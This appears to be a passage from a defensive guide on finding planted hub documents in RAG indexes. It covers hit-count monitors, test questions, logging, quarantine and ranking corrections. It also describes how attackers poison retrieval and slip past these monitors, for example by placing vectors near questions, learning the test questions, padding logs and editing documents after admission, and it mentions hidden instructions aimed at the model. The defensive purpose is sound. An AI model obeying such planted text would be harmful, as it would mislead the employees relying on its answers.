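A high hub rate means that the retriever returns a document for many more test questions than it does most others. This can be useful to know even if nobody planted the document, because a vague page that keeps appearing for the wrong questions pushes better pages out of the results. The company may want to rewrite, split or remove it.

The score doesn't show why a document has so many hits, who wrote it or whether it contains anything harmful. Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content. Automatically quarantining or deleting every flagged document would mostly affect honest ones. With Pathak and Sharma's threshold, it would affect most of the natural hubs, possibly including some that staff rely on.

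How far the score is above the usual range for natural hubs also matters. In the corpus of 100,000 documents, a natural hub typically had six hits, so that count alone is hardly suspicious. One document had 368 hits, 23 times the 99th percentile for natural hubs. A reviewer should open that one immediately, and topic spread would help show whether a single popular subject could explain the count.

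Even a document with a very high score may be more likely to be honest than planted. Suppose a threshold above nearly all the natural hubs flags 0.01% of honest documents and every planted one. In the example with ten planted documents in a million, reviewers would have to open about 110 documents, about 100 of them honest. A flagged document would then have a 1 in 11 chance of being planted, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a document picked at random.

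## Which questions should the monitor count?

A document's hub rate depends on the test questions as well as on the document. In the small log at the beginning, for example, the office notes would have no hits if the defender had tested the index only with questions about expenses.

A defender can take test questions from the system's log, have a language model write them, or download public ones. The defender can also search without questions, using the embedding of a stored document or of a cluster's centre to find the closest items.

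| Source | What it covers | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged user questions | What people ask, in their own words | Privacy | Subjects nobody has asked about yet |
| Synthetic questions | Any subject the defender chooses | Model calls and checking | Some of the ways real users phrase things |
| Public question sets | Common ways of asking | Very little | The company's own subjects |
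| Sampled document embeddings | Subjects in proportion to their number of documents | Very little | Regions that contain questions but few documents |
| Cluster centres | Each region of the corpus once | Clustering the corpus | The same regions, and detail within each cluster |

Embeddings from the corpus are the most convenient because they are already in the index and reveal nothing about users. Cisco's detector can combine them with real questions, but in the tests with planted hubs, Habler and colleagues used only random documents and cluster centres, in equal numbers. Li and colleagues' filter against their own Black-Hole Attack also relied on the corpus and failed badly against one version of the attack.

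### A filter that searched with documents

The filter sorts the stored vectors into clusters and picks 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster, but at least one, as test questions. For HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages, that is roughly 5,200 searches. The filter then counts how many searches return each vector and removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median of the nonzero counts.

Li and colleagues tested the monitor against an attacker who had exported the database and against one who used only public questions to choose where to put the planted vectors.

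The test measured success by the share of the top ten results that were planted vectors, averaged over 3,000 real questions. A share of 77% therefore means that an average of 7.7 of the ten results were planted. In the same test, 93% of questions had at least one planted result.

| Dataset | Placed using the database, before filter | After filter | Placed using public questions, before filter | After filter |
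|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 7.1% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 1.5% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 1.6% | 81.5% | 68.1% |

The filter cut the malicious share by more than 90% on every dataset against the attacker who used the database. Recall in the top ten stayed between 94.5% and 96.3%, so the strict threshold did little damage to ordinary searches. The filter cut the malicious share by only 2% on HotpotQA and 16% on Natural Questions against the attacker who used public questions.

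The filter failed because questions and documents occupy different regions of the embedding space. Suppose travel documents have embeddings close to (1, 0) and travel questions have embeddings close to (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between a question and a typical document is then about 0.6. A vector planted at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of about 1 with the questions, so it outranks every travel document when somebody asks about travel. But when the filter searches with a travel document, the planted vector scores only about 0.6, while the other travel documents score close to 1. The planted vector gets no hit, and the filter leaves it in the index.

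The result on MS MARCO was less extreme, with a cut of 55%. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Questions and passages may overlap more in that dataset, which would also help explain why the attack with public questions was weakest there.

They also tested SeCon-RAG, a defence that flags vectors too close to the centre of a cluster of documents. With 10,000 clusters on HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the vectors placed using the database and 13.5% of those placed using public questions. SeCon-RAG's filter doesn't count hits, so the weakness probably comes from using documents as the reference, whatever the defender calculates from them.

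Cisco's results seem to contradict this. The detector found nearly all the planted hubs without running any real questions, even though the attack had optimised those hubs for questions. But each hub attracted questions of all kinds in a collection of about 5,000 items, and was probably central enough to attract documents too. In the Black-Hole Attack, each of the many planted vectors needed to attract only the questions near it. Searching with documents may therefore be enough to find one very broad hub in a small collection, but it is a poor way to find many vectors placed among the questions. Habler and colleagues list the need for representative questions as a limitation of their detector.

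### Using public questions for defence

The attack with public questions works because questions from different datasets tend to lie in similar regions, even when their subjects differ. A defender can also download the same public datasets, embed the questions with the system's own model and use them as test questions. These should retrieve many of the vectors that the filter missed. Li and colleagues tested only probes drawn from the corpus, so nobody has yet shown how much public questions would help.

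Research on reducing natural hubs gives some indirect evidence. Several methods store a bank of sample questions and lower the scores of items that are close to too many of them. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) compared banks of questions from the same dataset, similar datasets and very different ones in tests on video search. The best methods worked well with questions from the same or a similar dataset, but some of them worked less well with very different ones. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) found that even training questions from the same dataset could be a poor substitute for the test questions. With a bank of training questions, some methods improved the results little and occasionally made them worse.

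These experiments measured search quality, not detection, but they suggest that a help desk should use questions from other help desks before general trivia.

The defender also has to embed the questions the same way the live system does. For example, the encoder Pathak and Sharma used takes a short instruction before each question but not before a document. Leaving out the instruction would shift the test questions' embeddings away from those of real questions.

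Testing with both questions and documents may reveal more than testing with either alone, because a vector planted among the questions should get many hits from questions and hardly any from documents. A legitimate FAQ page might show the same pattern, since it consists partly of questions, so a reviewer would still need to read the page.

### Logged questions

The log is the only source that shows what this system's users ask and how they phrase it. Using it also takes little extra compute, because the retriever has already run the searches. If the system records the top-k results for each question, the defender only has to add up the hits. If the system rewrites questions before searching, the log should contain the rewritten version, because that is what the retriever received.

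Logged questions also show demand, or how much people ask about a subject. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested groups of planted documents that together fill the results for one question. Before anyone searches, such a group looks just like a legitimate batch of documents on a niche subject. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best classifier limited to documents and stored test questions caught 4.2% of the attacks. A detector with access to demand in live retrieval caught all of them.

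Raw counts from a log can mislead. If 300 employees ask about the same holiday form in one week, the document that answers them gets 300 hits from essentially one question. Counting each distinct question once avoids this, although near-identical wordings will still be counted separately unless the defender groups them.

The mix of questions also changes over time. In *The Effects of Query Bursts on Web Search*, Subašić and Castillo (2010) used a year of web-search logs to study periods of heightened interest in a topic. A company would see such a burst after announcing a merger. A log from the month before might contain no questions about the merger, so a document planted to exploit the announcement would have had no hits. The defender can add questions about a planned announcement before it happens.

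Search engines have long had to deal with attackers in their logs. Castillo, Corsi and colleagues (2008), in *Query-log mining for detecting spam*, looked for signs of spam in records of people's searches. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a later survey, covers both using such data to detect spam and spammers' attempts to falsify it. Bordino, in *Coniunge Et Impera*, reports very good results recognising spam queries in search logs without labelled examples.

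Falsifying the log is a risk for RAG systems as well. Suppose the retriever returns a planted document for 100 of 10,000 logged questions, a hub rate of 1%. An insider could halve that rate by having a script ask another 10,000 different questions about printers. Limiting how many questions each account can contribute to the count makes this harder.

### Privacy

A question about parental leave or reporting a manager can reveal something about the person asking. If such questions are kept in a security log, reviewers have a reason to read them, and anyone who steals the log can read them too.

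The monitor doesn't need users' identities, so the defender can remove account names before the scan and store only each document's hits per topic afterwards. But a question may itself name somebody, and without the questions a reviewer can't see why the retriever returned a flagged document. One compromise is to keep the questions for a few weeks and let reviewers see only those that retrieved a flagged document.

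Storing questions as embeddings instead of text does little to protect them. Li and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from its embedding, often closely enough to preserve the meaning. A company should therefore protect question embeddings as carefully as the questions themselves.

### Synthetic questions

A new system has no log of user questions, and some companies may decide not to keep one. A language model can write test questions instead, including questions on subjects that nobody has asked about yet. Writing one question per chunk for an index of 100,000 chunks takes 100,000 model calls, so a defender may prefer to sample a few thousand chunks or write questions from a list of subjects.

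Questions written from a chunk tend to match it easily because the writer reuses its words, as people probably did in one of Karpukhin and colleagues' datasets. An employee who asks about "getting home after the late shift" may not use any word from the taxi policy, but a model writing questions from that policy probably will. Synthetic questions may therefore lie closer to the documents than real ones do, so a monitor that uses them may miss some of the same planted vectors it would miss using document embeddings.

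Writing questions from unchecked documents is also risky. If the sample includes a poisoned document, the model will write questions that the document appears to answer, which makes its hits look legitimate. Any instructions hidden in the document will also reach the model. Writing questions from a list of subjects from the company's departments avoids both problems, and a few dozen real questions can show the model how staff write.

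### Subjects that nobody has asked about

Pathak and Sharma sorted their corpus of 100,000 documents into 500 topic clusters, but only 328 of these contained any of the 10,200 available questions. More than a third of the clusters would have had none, so they added the centres of all 500 clusters to the test questions.

A cluster centre is a useful minimum, and clustering is feasible even for a very large corpus. Li and colleagues clustered 100 million vectors in less than three hours on one high-end graphics processor. But a single centre can give each document only one hit, and the alarm in Pathak and Sharma's test needed about four. A document planted in one of the 172 topics without questions would also need hits from other topics to trigger the alarm.

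A subject's share of the documents can also be very different from its share of the questions. TREC-COVID, a collection on the coronavirus pandemic, supplied about 34,000 documents in the same corpus but only 50 questions, which is a third of the documents and about 0.5% of the questions. Pathak and Sharma report that a planted hub can be effective in such an isolated domain and still escape their check. If the defender sampled document embeddings at random, about a third of the sample would come from TREC-COVID.

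A planted document does no harm until somebody asks about its subject, which is a reason to take most test questions from real use. The rest of the corpus is still worth testing, because an attacker may plant a document months before its subject becomes popular.

### How many questions are enough?

Pathak and Sharma compared the hub rates from their test questions with a count based on every available question. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when both counts put the documents in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

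| Test questions | Rank correlation with the full count |
|---|---|
| 5,571 | 0.77 |
| 8,000 | 0.92 |
| All | 0.98 |

The 5,571 test questions consisted of about half of the available questions plus the 500 cluster centres. The remaining gap at full coverage probably comes from those centres, because a set sampled only from the questions reached 1.000.

Most of the disagreement behind the correlation of 0.77 probably concerns documents with few hits, which hardly matter. With ten results for each of 10,200 questions, the average document had about one hit in the full count. If the defender uses only half of the questions, a document with one hit has an even chance of losing it, which changes its rank a lot. A document with 102 hits would keep about 51, give or take 5, and would still be near the top. Even a correlation of 1 wouldn't guarantee that the ranking will hold for next year's questions,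 because the full count also depends on which questions it includes.

Sampling is a more serious problem for a document aimed at a small subject. Suppose questions about pensions make up 0.5% of all questions, and the retriever returns a planted document for half of them. The document then appears for 0.25% of all questions. In a random sample of 1,000 test questions, it gets an average of 2.5 hits, and the chance that it gets none is:

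(1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

The table shows how the chances change with the size of the sample.

| Test questions | Expected hits | Chance of no hits | Chance of fewer than four hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.25 | 29% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 76% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | Below 0.001% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 questions, the document would probably get at least one hit, but would have only about a one in four chance of setting off an alarm that requires four hits. Computing time is rarely a good reason to use so few questions. In Pathak and Sharma's system, scoring a new document took 0.18 milliseconds against 5,571 test questions and less than half a millisecond against all the questions. Running thousands of searches on an existing index is also quick if the index uses approximate search. Li and colleagues' filter took 0.6 to 17 seconds with approximate search, compared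 with 2,000 to 25,000 seconds with exact search.

A defender who is worried about pensions can also add pensions questions. Fifty of them would give the planted document about 25 hits. The defender should count these separately, because including them in the overall hub rate would make every legitimate pensions document look more popular than it is.

Habler and colleagues tested this kind of separate count on a collection containing 10 topic-specific hubs they had planted and 15 harmless hubs retrieved for all kinds of questions. When the detector counted every question, the 10 documents reviewers could inspect were all harmless hubs. When it counted only questions on the targeted subject, it found all the planted hubs. This requires knowing which subject to check, so in practice the defender has to repeat the count for each subject.

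### Keeping the test questions secret

An attacker who knows the test questions can target the gaps between them. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma placed a document's embedding exactly on one question at a time and calculated whether their earlier check would admit it. The check admitted the document for 50.6% of the questions. The rate was higher for questions far from the average direction of all questions (60.9%) than for questions close to it (38.4%), because fewer test questions lie far from the average.

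Their attacker knew every test question, which is a strong assumption for an outsider. The assumption is more realistic if the defender uses only a public dataset or an insider can read the monitor's settings. Logged questions are harder for an outsider to obtain, and the defender can replace some of the test questions before each scan. Keeping the rest unchanged helps, because otherwise a rise in a document's hub rate may only reflect the new questions.

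## When should the check run, and what should follow an alarm?

A defender can count a document's hits before it enters the index, in a nightly or weekly scan, or during live searches. The timing determines how often a planted document reaches the model before anyone reacts. The table shows how many times, on average, a document that the retriever returns for 1% or 20% of the company's 10,000 daily questions reaches the model before a check detects it.

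| Check | First evidence | Document at 1% | Document at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before indexing | Test questions that would retrieve the document | 0 | 0 |
| Nightly scan | Test questions that do retrieve it | 50 | 1,000 |
| Weekly scan | The same | 350 | 7,000 |
| Live log, with an alarm after 20 retrievals | Employees' own questions | 20 | 20 |

These figures assume that the check works, and they exclude the time reviewers take to respond. If reviewers take a day after the alarm to remove the document at 20%, it reaches the model another 2,000 times. That brings the total to about 2,000 with the live alarm and 3,000 with the nightly scan, so a live alarm is worth much less if nobody answers it until the next day.

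Only a check before indexing can prevent exposure altogether, but its result depends on the test questions and on the corpus at the time. Suppose a planted document ranks eleventh for questions about taxis, and the company then deletes an old travel policy that ranked above it. The planted document moves into the top ten without having changed, and only a later scan or the live log would reveal it. The live log also covers questions that nobody thought to test. Pathak and Sharma keep a periodic scan as a backup for questions outside their test set. A company that adds a check before indexing also needs to scan its existing documents at least once.

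### Counting hits before a document is indexed

The admission check by Pathak and Sharma stores the similarity of the tenth-best document for each test question. A new document gets a hit for every question where its own similarity is higher than the stored one. The check admits the document if its hub rate is low enough. Otherwise, it quarantines the document for review, and the retriever can't return it in the meantime.

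Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Test question | Tenth-best similarity | New document's similarity | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I claim a taxi home after a late meeting? | 0.71 | 0.58 | No |
| How long is parental leave? | 0.66 | 0.57 | No |
| Why does the third-floor printer keep jamming? | 0.52 | 0.56 | Yes |
| What happens to my contract after the merger? | 0.41 | 0.55 | Yes |

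The document is about equally similar to all four questions, but it gets hits only where the corpus has few good matches. This could cause false alarms when a company starts writing about a new subject. The first honest document on the merger would beat the stored number for nearly every merger question. Pathak and Sharma used a threshold of about four hits, so a handful of merger questions would be enough to quarantine it. A reviewer could clear it quickly, but the delay would come just when employees want to know about the merger.

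According to the paper's text, the check admits a document whose score equals the threshold, but the published algorithm quarantines it. Anyone who builds the check should decide which rule to use, because the threshold is so low that a single hit matters, and many documents could meet it exactly, with four hits.

The stored scores also have to be the ones the live system uses for ranking. Pathak and Sharma tested dense retrieval of single passages. With BM25, every new document slightly changes the word weights and the average document length, so the stored scores gradually become inaccurate. If the system re-ranks its results, beating the tenth-best similarity doesn't guarantee a place in the final list. The check would still be useful in such a system, but the defender would have to retest its accuracy.

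### Keeping the stored numbers current

Adding a document to the index or removing one changes the tenth-best similarity for some questions. Recalculating it for all 5,571 questions took 0.56 seconds with 10,000 documents and 4.2 seconds with 80,000, which is too slow to repeat for every new document in a large corpus.

Pathak and Sharma therefore store each question's 50 highest similarities and the documents they belong to. When the system adds a document, the software inserts its similarity into each list where it ranks among the top 50, dropping the lowest value if the list is full. When the system deletes a document, the software removes it from the lists, so the eleventh value may become the tenth. A list can lose 40 documents without replacement before the software has to search the whole corpus again for that question.

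This took about 0.72 milliseconds per added document and about 0.1 per deleted one, with no clear increase from 10,000 to 80,000 documents. The results matched a full recalculation exactly. But the test used only 200 random updates at each corpus size and never had to refill a list. Deleting thousands of related documents at once might cause many refills, each of which takes longer in a larger corpus.

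An edit should count as a deletion followed by an addition. Otherwise, an attacker could upload a harmless page, wait until it passes the check, and then replace the text. Switching embedding models changes every similarity, so the defender then has to rebuild all the lists and choose a new threshold.

The threshold should change slowly. An attacker could add many documents that each get a moderate number of hits, so that such counts start to look normal. If the software then recalculated the threshold from the current corpus, the threshold would rise and a stronger hub would pass the check. Pathak and Sharma propose setting the threshold from a slowly updated external baseline, but they did not test this defense against the attack.

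### What the check costs

The table shows how long each step of adding a document took in their system, with 100,000 documents on an Apple laptop.

| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Calculating the embedding | 26.4 ms |
| Counting the hits | 0.18 ms |
| Updating the stored similarities | 0.72 ms |
| Adding the document to the index | 2.0 ms |
| Total | 29.3 ms |

The check takes 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds spent on each chunk, or about 3%, so it would add 0.18 seconds for a handbook of 200 chunks. The time to count hits stayed nearly constant as the index grew to a million items, although the items beyond the first 100,000 were synthetic.

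The percentage is small mainly because calculating the embedding takes so long. If the embeddings are already calculated, adding a document takes only 2.9 milliseconds, and the check's 0.9 milliseconds are about 31% of that. In a test with eight parallel processes, the check reduced the number of documents added per second from 4,951 to 3,523, a loss of 29%. Few companies add documents that fast, so for most of them the slowdown is unlikely to be a reason to skip the check. Reviewing the quarantined documents will probably be a larger burden. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a company that adds 500 chunks a day would have about five false alarms a day to review.

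Large systems usually use approximate search, which examines only part of the index and sometimes misses a good match. The tenth-best similarity it finds can therefore be too low, which makes it easier for a new document to get a hit. Pathak and Sharma repeated their decisions with HNSW, a common approximate index that found 93–96% of the true top ten. Only 1.2% of the decisions changed, none of them about the 64 planted hubs.

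Of the 72 changed decisions, 58 were about natural hubs, which made up a sixth of the test documents but only 1% of the corpus. Among randomly chosen documents, 8 of 2,000 decisions (0.4%) changed, which is probably a better estimate for ordinary use. Approximate search therefore seems to be a minor problem for this check, at least with an index this accurate.

### Scanning the whole index

Cisco's detector is designed for periodic scans, and Habler and colleagues list checks during indexing as future work. A scan can use the system's real search method, including re-ranking, and it covers documents that entered the index before any checks were in place.

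Approximate search can make a scan fast enough to run every night, as Li and colleagues showed with their filter. Reviewing the flagged documents takes far longer. With an alert budget of 0.1%, a scan of a million documents flags 1,000 for review, even if none were planted. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 83 hours.

Most of those documents would be natural hubs, and the next scan would flag many of them again. Reviewers could save a lot of time by storing each decision with a fingerprint of the text and looking at the document again only if its text changes or its hub rate rises substantially.

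Scans also need a baseline from before a possible attack, because a large share of planted hubs changes what counts as a normal score. Habler and colleagues planted hubs that made up between 0.1% and 30% of five collections and measured how often a planted hub had a higher hit score than an honest document. Planted hubs always scored higher when they made up no more than 2% of a collection. At 30%, they scored higher 82% of the time on average, and only 62% of the time in a collection of computer code. An attacker who adds that many documents should be easy to notice in another way, and the paper suggests an alarm for unusually fast additions.

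### What OWASP and MITRE say about logs

Public guidance supports logging retrievals but doesn't explain how to find a hub in the log. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security advice, recommends "detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities" in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* to detect and respond to suspicious behaviour. Nobody can change an entry in an immutable log, so an insider can't erase the record of a planted document. OWASP doesn't specify any fields, statistics or alarm thresholds.

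MITRE's catalogue includes a general measure called AI Telemetry Logging. According to PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes the catalogue, the measure covers the inputs and outputs of AI models and, for agents, their intermediate steps, data access and tool use. The site's entry on RAG poisoning lists no defences, but MITRE may have added some since the entry was copied.

MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2020) warns that malicious prompts that enter through email, shared documents or a ticketing system may remain for a long time and affect many users and several AI tools. A defender therefore needs a log that goes back further than the last scan.

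### A live monitor

The design below combines ideas from the studies, none of which tested it as a whole. Its thresholds are examples that each company would have to replace with values from its own log.

For every retrieved chunk, the log needs these fields.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Time | Counting per hour, day and week |
| The question as the retriever received it, and its topic | Topic spread, and review after an alarm |
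| A pseudonym for the account | Limiting how much one person or script can add to a count |
| Chunk, file and version | Adding up chunks and noticing edits |
| Uploader, source and date added | Totals by source, and comparison with other new files |
| Rank before and after re-ranking | Finding hubs that a later step hides |
| Whether the chunk entered the prompt, and which answer followed | Finding the affected answers |

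If the company deletes employees' questions after a few weeks to protect privacy, the immutable log can't contain their text. A reviewer who discovers a planted document months later could then list the affected answers but would not know what the employees had asked.

The monitor could count retrievals over the past hour, the past day and the past 30 days. If employees ask all 10,000 questions in an eight-hour day, they ask about 1,250 an hour. A document retrieved for 20% of questions would then get about 250 retrievals an hour and stand out almost immediately. The document retrieved for 1% would get only about 12, so its daily count would be easier to judge. The 30-day count is for documents whose retrievals increase slowly.

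A document added this morning has no history, so the monitor can compare it with earlier documents at the same age. Suppose 99.9% of last year's new files had fewer than 15 retrievals on their first day. A new file with 40 retrievals is then unusual, but it may be the holiday form that everyone is asking about. Topic spread helps distinguish a popular form from a poisoned document. If the 40 retrievals came from 14 of the 20 topics in roughly equal numbers, the spread would be about 0.88, and the monitor should alert somebody at once. If all 40 came from one topic, the file could wait in the ordinary review queue, but it would still need a review because an attacker may have planted it for that topic.

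The check should compare an older document's retrieval rate with its own past rate. An expenses policy retrieved 100 times a day for a year is unremarkable, but a file that goes from one retrieval a week to 50 a day is worth investigating. The cause may be an edit, the deletion of a competing document or a sudden interest in the subject, and the version field would show whether the file was edited.

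Access rights can make a document's hub rate misleadingly low. An email in one employee's mailbox can appear only for that person's questions. If the employee asked 10 of the 10,000 questions and the email matched two of them, its hub rate would be 20% for that employee but only 0.02% overall. The monitor should divide only by the number of questions from people who can retrieve the document. A single mailbox would still have very few questions, so running test questions against it would probably reveal more than waiting for live ones.

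The monitor should also compare each source's total retrievals with its share of the corpus. A high total can be innocent, for example if an imported dataset contains the company's most useful pages.

The best evidence for live monitoring is still *Coverage Is Not Containment*, where live demand revealed groups of planted documents that other signals missed. That experiment didn't include the windows or baselines described here.

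### Reading the document beside its questions

When a new document triggers an alarm, it is reasonable to quarantine it automatically before anyone reviews it, because employees don't yet rely on it and a false alarm only delays its release. Removing an old document can do more harm, since it might be the real expenses policy. An old document with a moderate score can stay available during review, but one that scores far above every natural hub should probably be removed from the search results before the review.

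Quarantine should be reversible and preserve the evidence. The system stops returning the document but keeps its text, embedding, version history and upload record. Deleting it immediately would make the investigation harder.

The reviewer then reads each retrieved chunk next to the questions that retrieved it. If the office notes explain why the printer jams, how long parental leave lasts and what the merger means for contracts, the retrievals make sense. A chunk that answers none of its questions may still be a natural hub. Text unrelated to the rest of the document is more suspicious, especially if it addresses the model or asks the reader to follow a link.

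The reviewer has to read the text that the model receives, which may differ from what appears on screen. OWASP gives the example of a CV that contains an instruction to recommend the candidate, written in white on a white background. Someone who opened the file would not see the instruction, but it would be in the extracted text. For long files, the scan for malicious content that Chang and colleagues recommend can help. It would be unwise to ask an AI assistant with access to email or company files to summarise a suspicious document, because the assistant would then receive any hidden instructions.

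Reading the text isn't enough if its embedding came from outside the system, because the text can be completely harmless, as in the Black-Hole Attack. Li and colleagues also cite work showing that fluent malicious text can pass automatic readability checks. To check such an embedding, the reviewer can run the system's own embedding model on the text and compare the result with the stored embedding. The two should match except for small rounding differences, and a large difference means that the stored embedding doesn't belong to the text.

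### Provenance as a second test

Natural and planted hubs can have similar hit counts, so the reviewer also needs to know where the document came from. It helps to know who uploaded it, when and from which account, whether the uploader normally writes about these subjects, and whether the named author recognises it.

The answers have to come from the system's own records. According to Li and colleagues, earlier research showed that attackers can get malicious texts past source checks by giving them invented but plausible sources. The words "Prepared by Human Resources" in a document don't prove where it came from. A record that an HR employee logged in and uploaded the file is useful evidence, but the employee could be the attacker, or someone could have stolen the account.

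Provenance works badly as the only test. Pathak and Sharma calculated that rejecting every document from an untrusted source would stop all their planted hubs, because they treated those as untrusted, but would also block every honest document from such a source. Keeping false alarms to 1% would require at least 99% of honest documents to come from trusted sources. That may be possible for a company handbook, but hardly for a mailbox or a collection of web pages.

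The two tests could work well together. Suppose 10% of honest documents come from untrusted sources and the hit count flags 1% of all honest documents. If origin and popularity are unrelated, only 0.1% of honest documents would be both untrusted and flagged, so reviewers could start with the documents that meet both conditions. Pathak and Sharma suggest such a combination but didn't build or test one. Flagged documents from trusted sources would still need review, because clearing them automatically would help any attacker with an employee's account.

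### Siblings and affected answers

An attacker who planted one document may have planted others. The reviewer can search for documents that came from the same account, source or import, were added at about the same time, or have nearly the same text or embedding. Cisco's detector already groups near-identical items, which makes the last of these searches easier.

Rerunning the questions that retrieved the document is also worthwhile, because removing it moves the eleventh-ranked document into the top ten, and that one may also be planted. If files from the same uploader keep moving into the top ten, the defender should quarantine everything from that uploader and review it together.

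The company can then use the log to find the answers that the document may have influenced. A document retrieved for 1% of questions would have entered about 700 prompts in a week. Not every answer will have used it, so the company could regenerate a sample of the answers without the document and compare them. It makes sense to start with answers that contained links or payment details, and with cases where an agent sent a message or opened private files. The company should also tell people who received a harmful answer, because removing the document doesn't correct what they have already read.

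MITRE notes that malicious instructions in a chat can keep affecting the model for the rest of that conversation, which may continue over several sessions. If the planted text is still in the conversation's history, the model can read it again even after the document is removed from the index. The company should end any such conversations and check whether other AI tools index the same source.

### Correcting the rankings instead

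A company could avoid much of this work if its retriever stopped favouring hubs. Querybank normalisation, one of the methods for reducing natural hubs, does this with a bank of typical questions. The system first records which items rank highly for questions in the bank, and how similar each item is to the bank questions closest to it. When a user's question has one of the recorded items in first place, the system recalculates the scores:

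corrected score = exp(β × s) / Σ exp(β × pᵢ)

Here, s is the item's similarity to the user's question, the pᵢ are its similarities to its closest bank questions, and β controls the strength of the correction. An item that is close to many bank questions has a large divisor, so its score falls.

For example, with ten bank questions per item and a β of 20, a planted picture that has a similarity of 0.39 with the user's question and 0.40 with each of its bank questions gets a corrected score of about 0.08. The correct picture has a lower similarity with the user's question, 0.31, but its similarity with its bank questions is only 0.25, so it scores about 0.33 and ranks higher.

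Zhang and colleagues tested this correction on their planted pictures. They made universal hubs for all captions, as well as hubs for captions containing a particular word and hubs for clusters of captions with similar meanings. The table shows how often each kind appeared for the captions it targeted.

| Planted picture | First place, uncorrected | First place, corrected | Top ten, uncorrected | Top ten, corrected |
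|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | 85.1% | 0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Hub for one word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Hub for one cluster | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

The correction worked very well against universal hubs. When nobody had planted anything, it also slightly improved searches, raising the share of captions with the correct picture in first place from 48.4% to 49.9%. It barely affected hubs aimed at a single cluster of captions. Zhang and colleagues explain that these hubs target captions very different from the typical questions in the bank, so the divisor stays small. The 25,000 captions formed 1,000 clusters of about 25 each, and a general bank may contain few questions like the captions in any one cluster.

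The top-ten figures matter more for RAG than the first-place figures, because the language model usually reads several results. If the model reads ten, a universal hub would still reach it for about one question in eight after the correction.

Keeping the correction current also takes a lot of computation. The system has to recalculate its records whenever the collection changes, and Zhang and colleagues expect a large service to need millions or even billions of bank questions. A variant that uses only part of the bank is over 100 times faster, but universal hubs reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions when it was used. A company could instead update the records every night, but a new hub would then go uncorrected until the next update, the same period of exposure as with a nightly scan.

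Li and colleagues tested three corrections that change the embeddings. Z-score normalisation rescales the numbers in each embedding to a common mean and spread. Centred L2 normalisation subtracts the average embedding from every item and scales the result to length 1. The third, noHub, calculates new embeddings designed to contain fewer hubs. The ranges cover HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions.

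| Correction | Planted share of top-ten results | Recall in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centred L2 normalisation | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Z-score normalisation seems to have had no benefit. The planted share was higher than the 53–77% that Li and colleagues reported for an attacker who used the database and faced no defence. noHub made the search practically useless. Centred L2 normalisation stopped most of the attack, but the loss of recall would be hard to accept in a help desk where employees need the right policy. Li and colleagues' hit-count filter also stopped most of the attack when the attacker used the database, and it lost far less recall, so removing the planted items was the better defence in that case.

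TrustRAG, another defence tested, sorts the ten results for each question into two groups and flags the denser one. It flagged 74% of the planted vectors placed using the database and 58% of those placed using public questions. The planted vectors usually left room for only one to three clean documents among the ten results. TrustRAG also leaves the planted vectors in the database, so they return for the next question.

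Ordinary re-ranking didn't solve the problem either. In Li and colleagues' test with LongRAG, a complete question-answering system, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three datasets, even with the largest number of re-ranked candidates they tried.

After a review, it may be useful to lower a document's ranking instead of removing it. Habler and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the similarity scores of flagged items. This would suit a natural hub that answers some questions well but keeps appearing for others, since it would still rank first where it is clearly the best match. A document that contains a malicious instruction should be removed from the index, because a penalty only makes the model less likely to read it.

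## Which poisoned documents does the signal miss?

A hit count can only reveal documents that the retriever returns unusually often. An attacker who wants to mislead people about pensions, or change a single answer, doesn't need documents that are retrieved that often. And if an attacker adds enough documents, a high count is no longer unusual. Researchers have tested several other checks that might catch such documents, with mixed results.

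### Hubs for one subject

Zhang and colleagues targeted pictures at captions containing a particular word. The pictures appeared in the top ten results for 61.7% of those captions, but for at most 0.7% of the others.

The planted picture appears for 0.7% of the captions without the word, while the average picture appears for 0.2% of all captions, since each caption returns ten of about 5,000 pictures. Suppose 250 of the 25,000 captions contain the word. The planted picture then gets about 154 hits from those captions and 173 from the rest, or 327 in total. That is 6.5 times the average of 50, but the strongest natural hub in *MINER*'s clean image collection had about eight times the average. A reviewer who checks overall counts would therefore find the planted picture among clean ones. If the defender counts only the captions with the word, the planted picture is easy to spot because it has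 about 300 times the average.

The hubs aimed at a cluster of captions were more effective, but they also appeared in the top ten for 18.4% of the other captions. That is about 4,600 captions, or 92 times the average, so an overall count would catch them easily. The word-based hubs are much harder to find, and querybank normalisation barely affected them.

### Does counting by topic help?

The obvious remedy is to count questions separately for each topic, but the two groups that tested this disagree about its value. In Habler and colleagues' overall scan, harmless hubs took all 10 places. When they counted only questions on the targeted subject, they found all 10 of their topic-specific hubs.

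Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from scoring documents separately by topic. They calculated a robust z-score for each document in each of 500 topics, kept each document's highest score, and compared this method with a single count over all questions. The table shows what each method caught as they moved the planted hubs further from questions on other topics.

| Questions on the topic that retrieve the hub | All questions that retrieve it | Caught by the overall count | Caught by the per-topic score |
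|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 59% | 6.6% | 100% | 100% |
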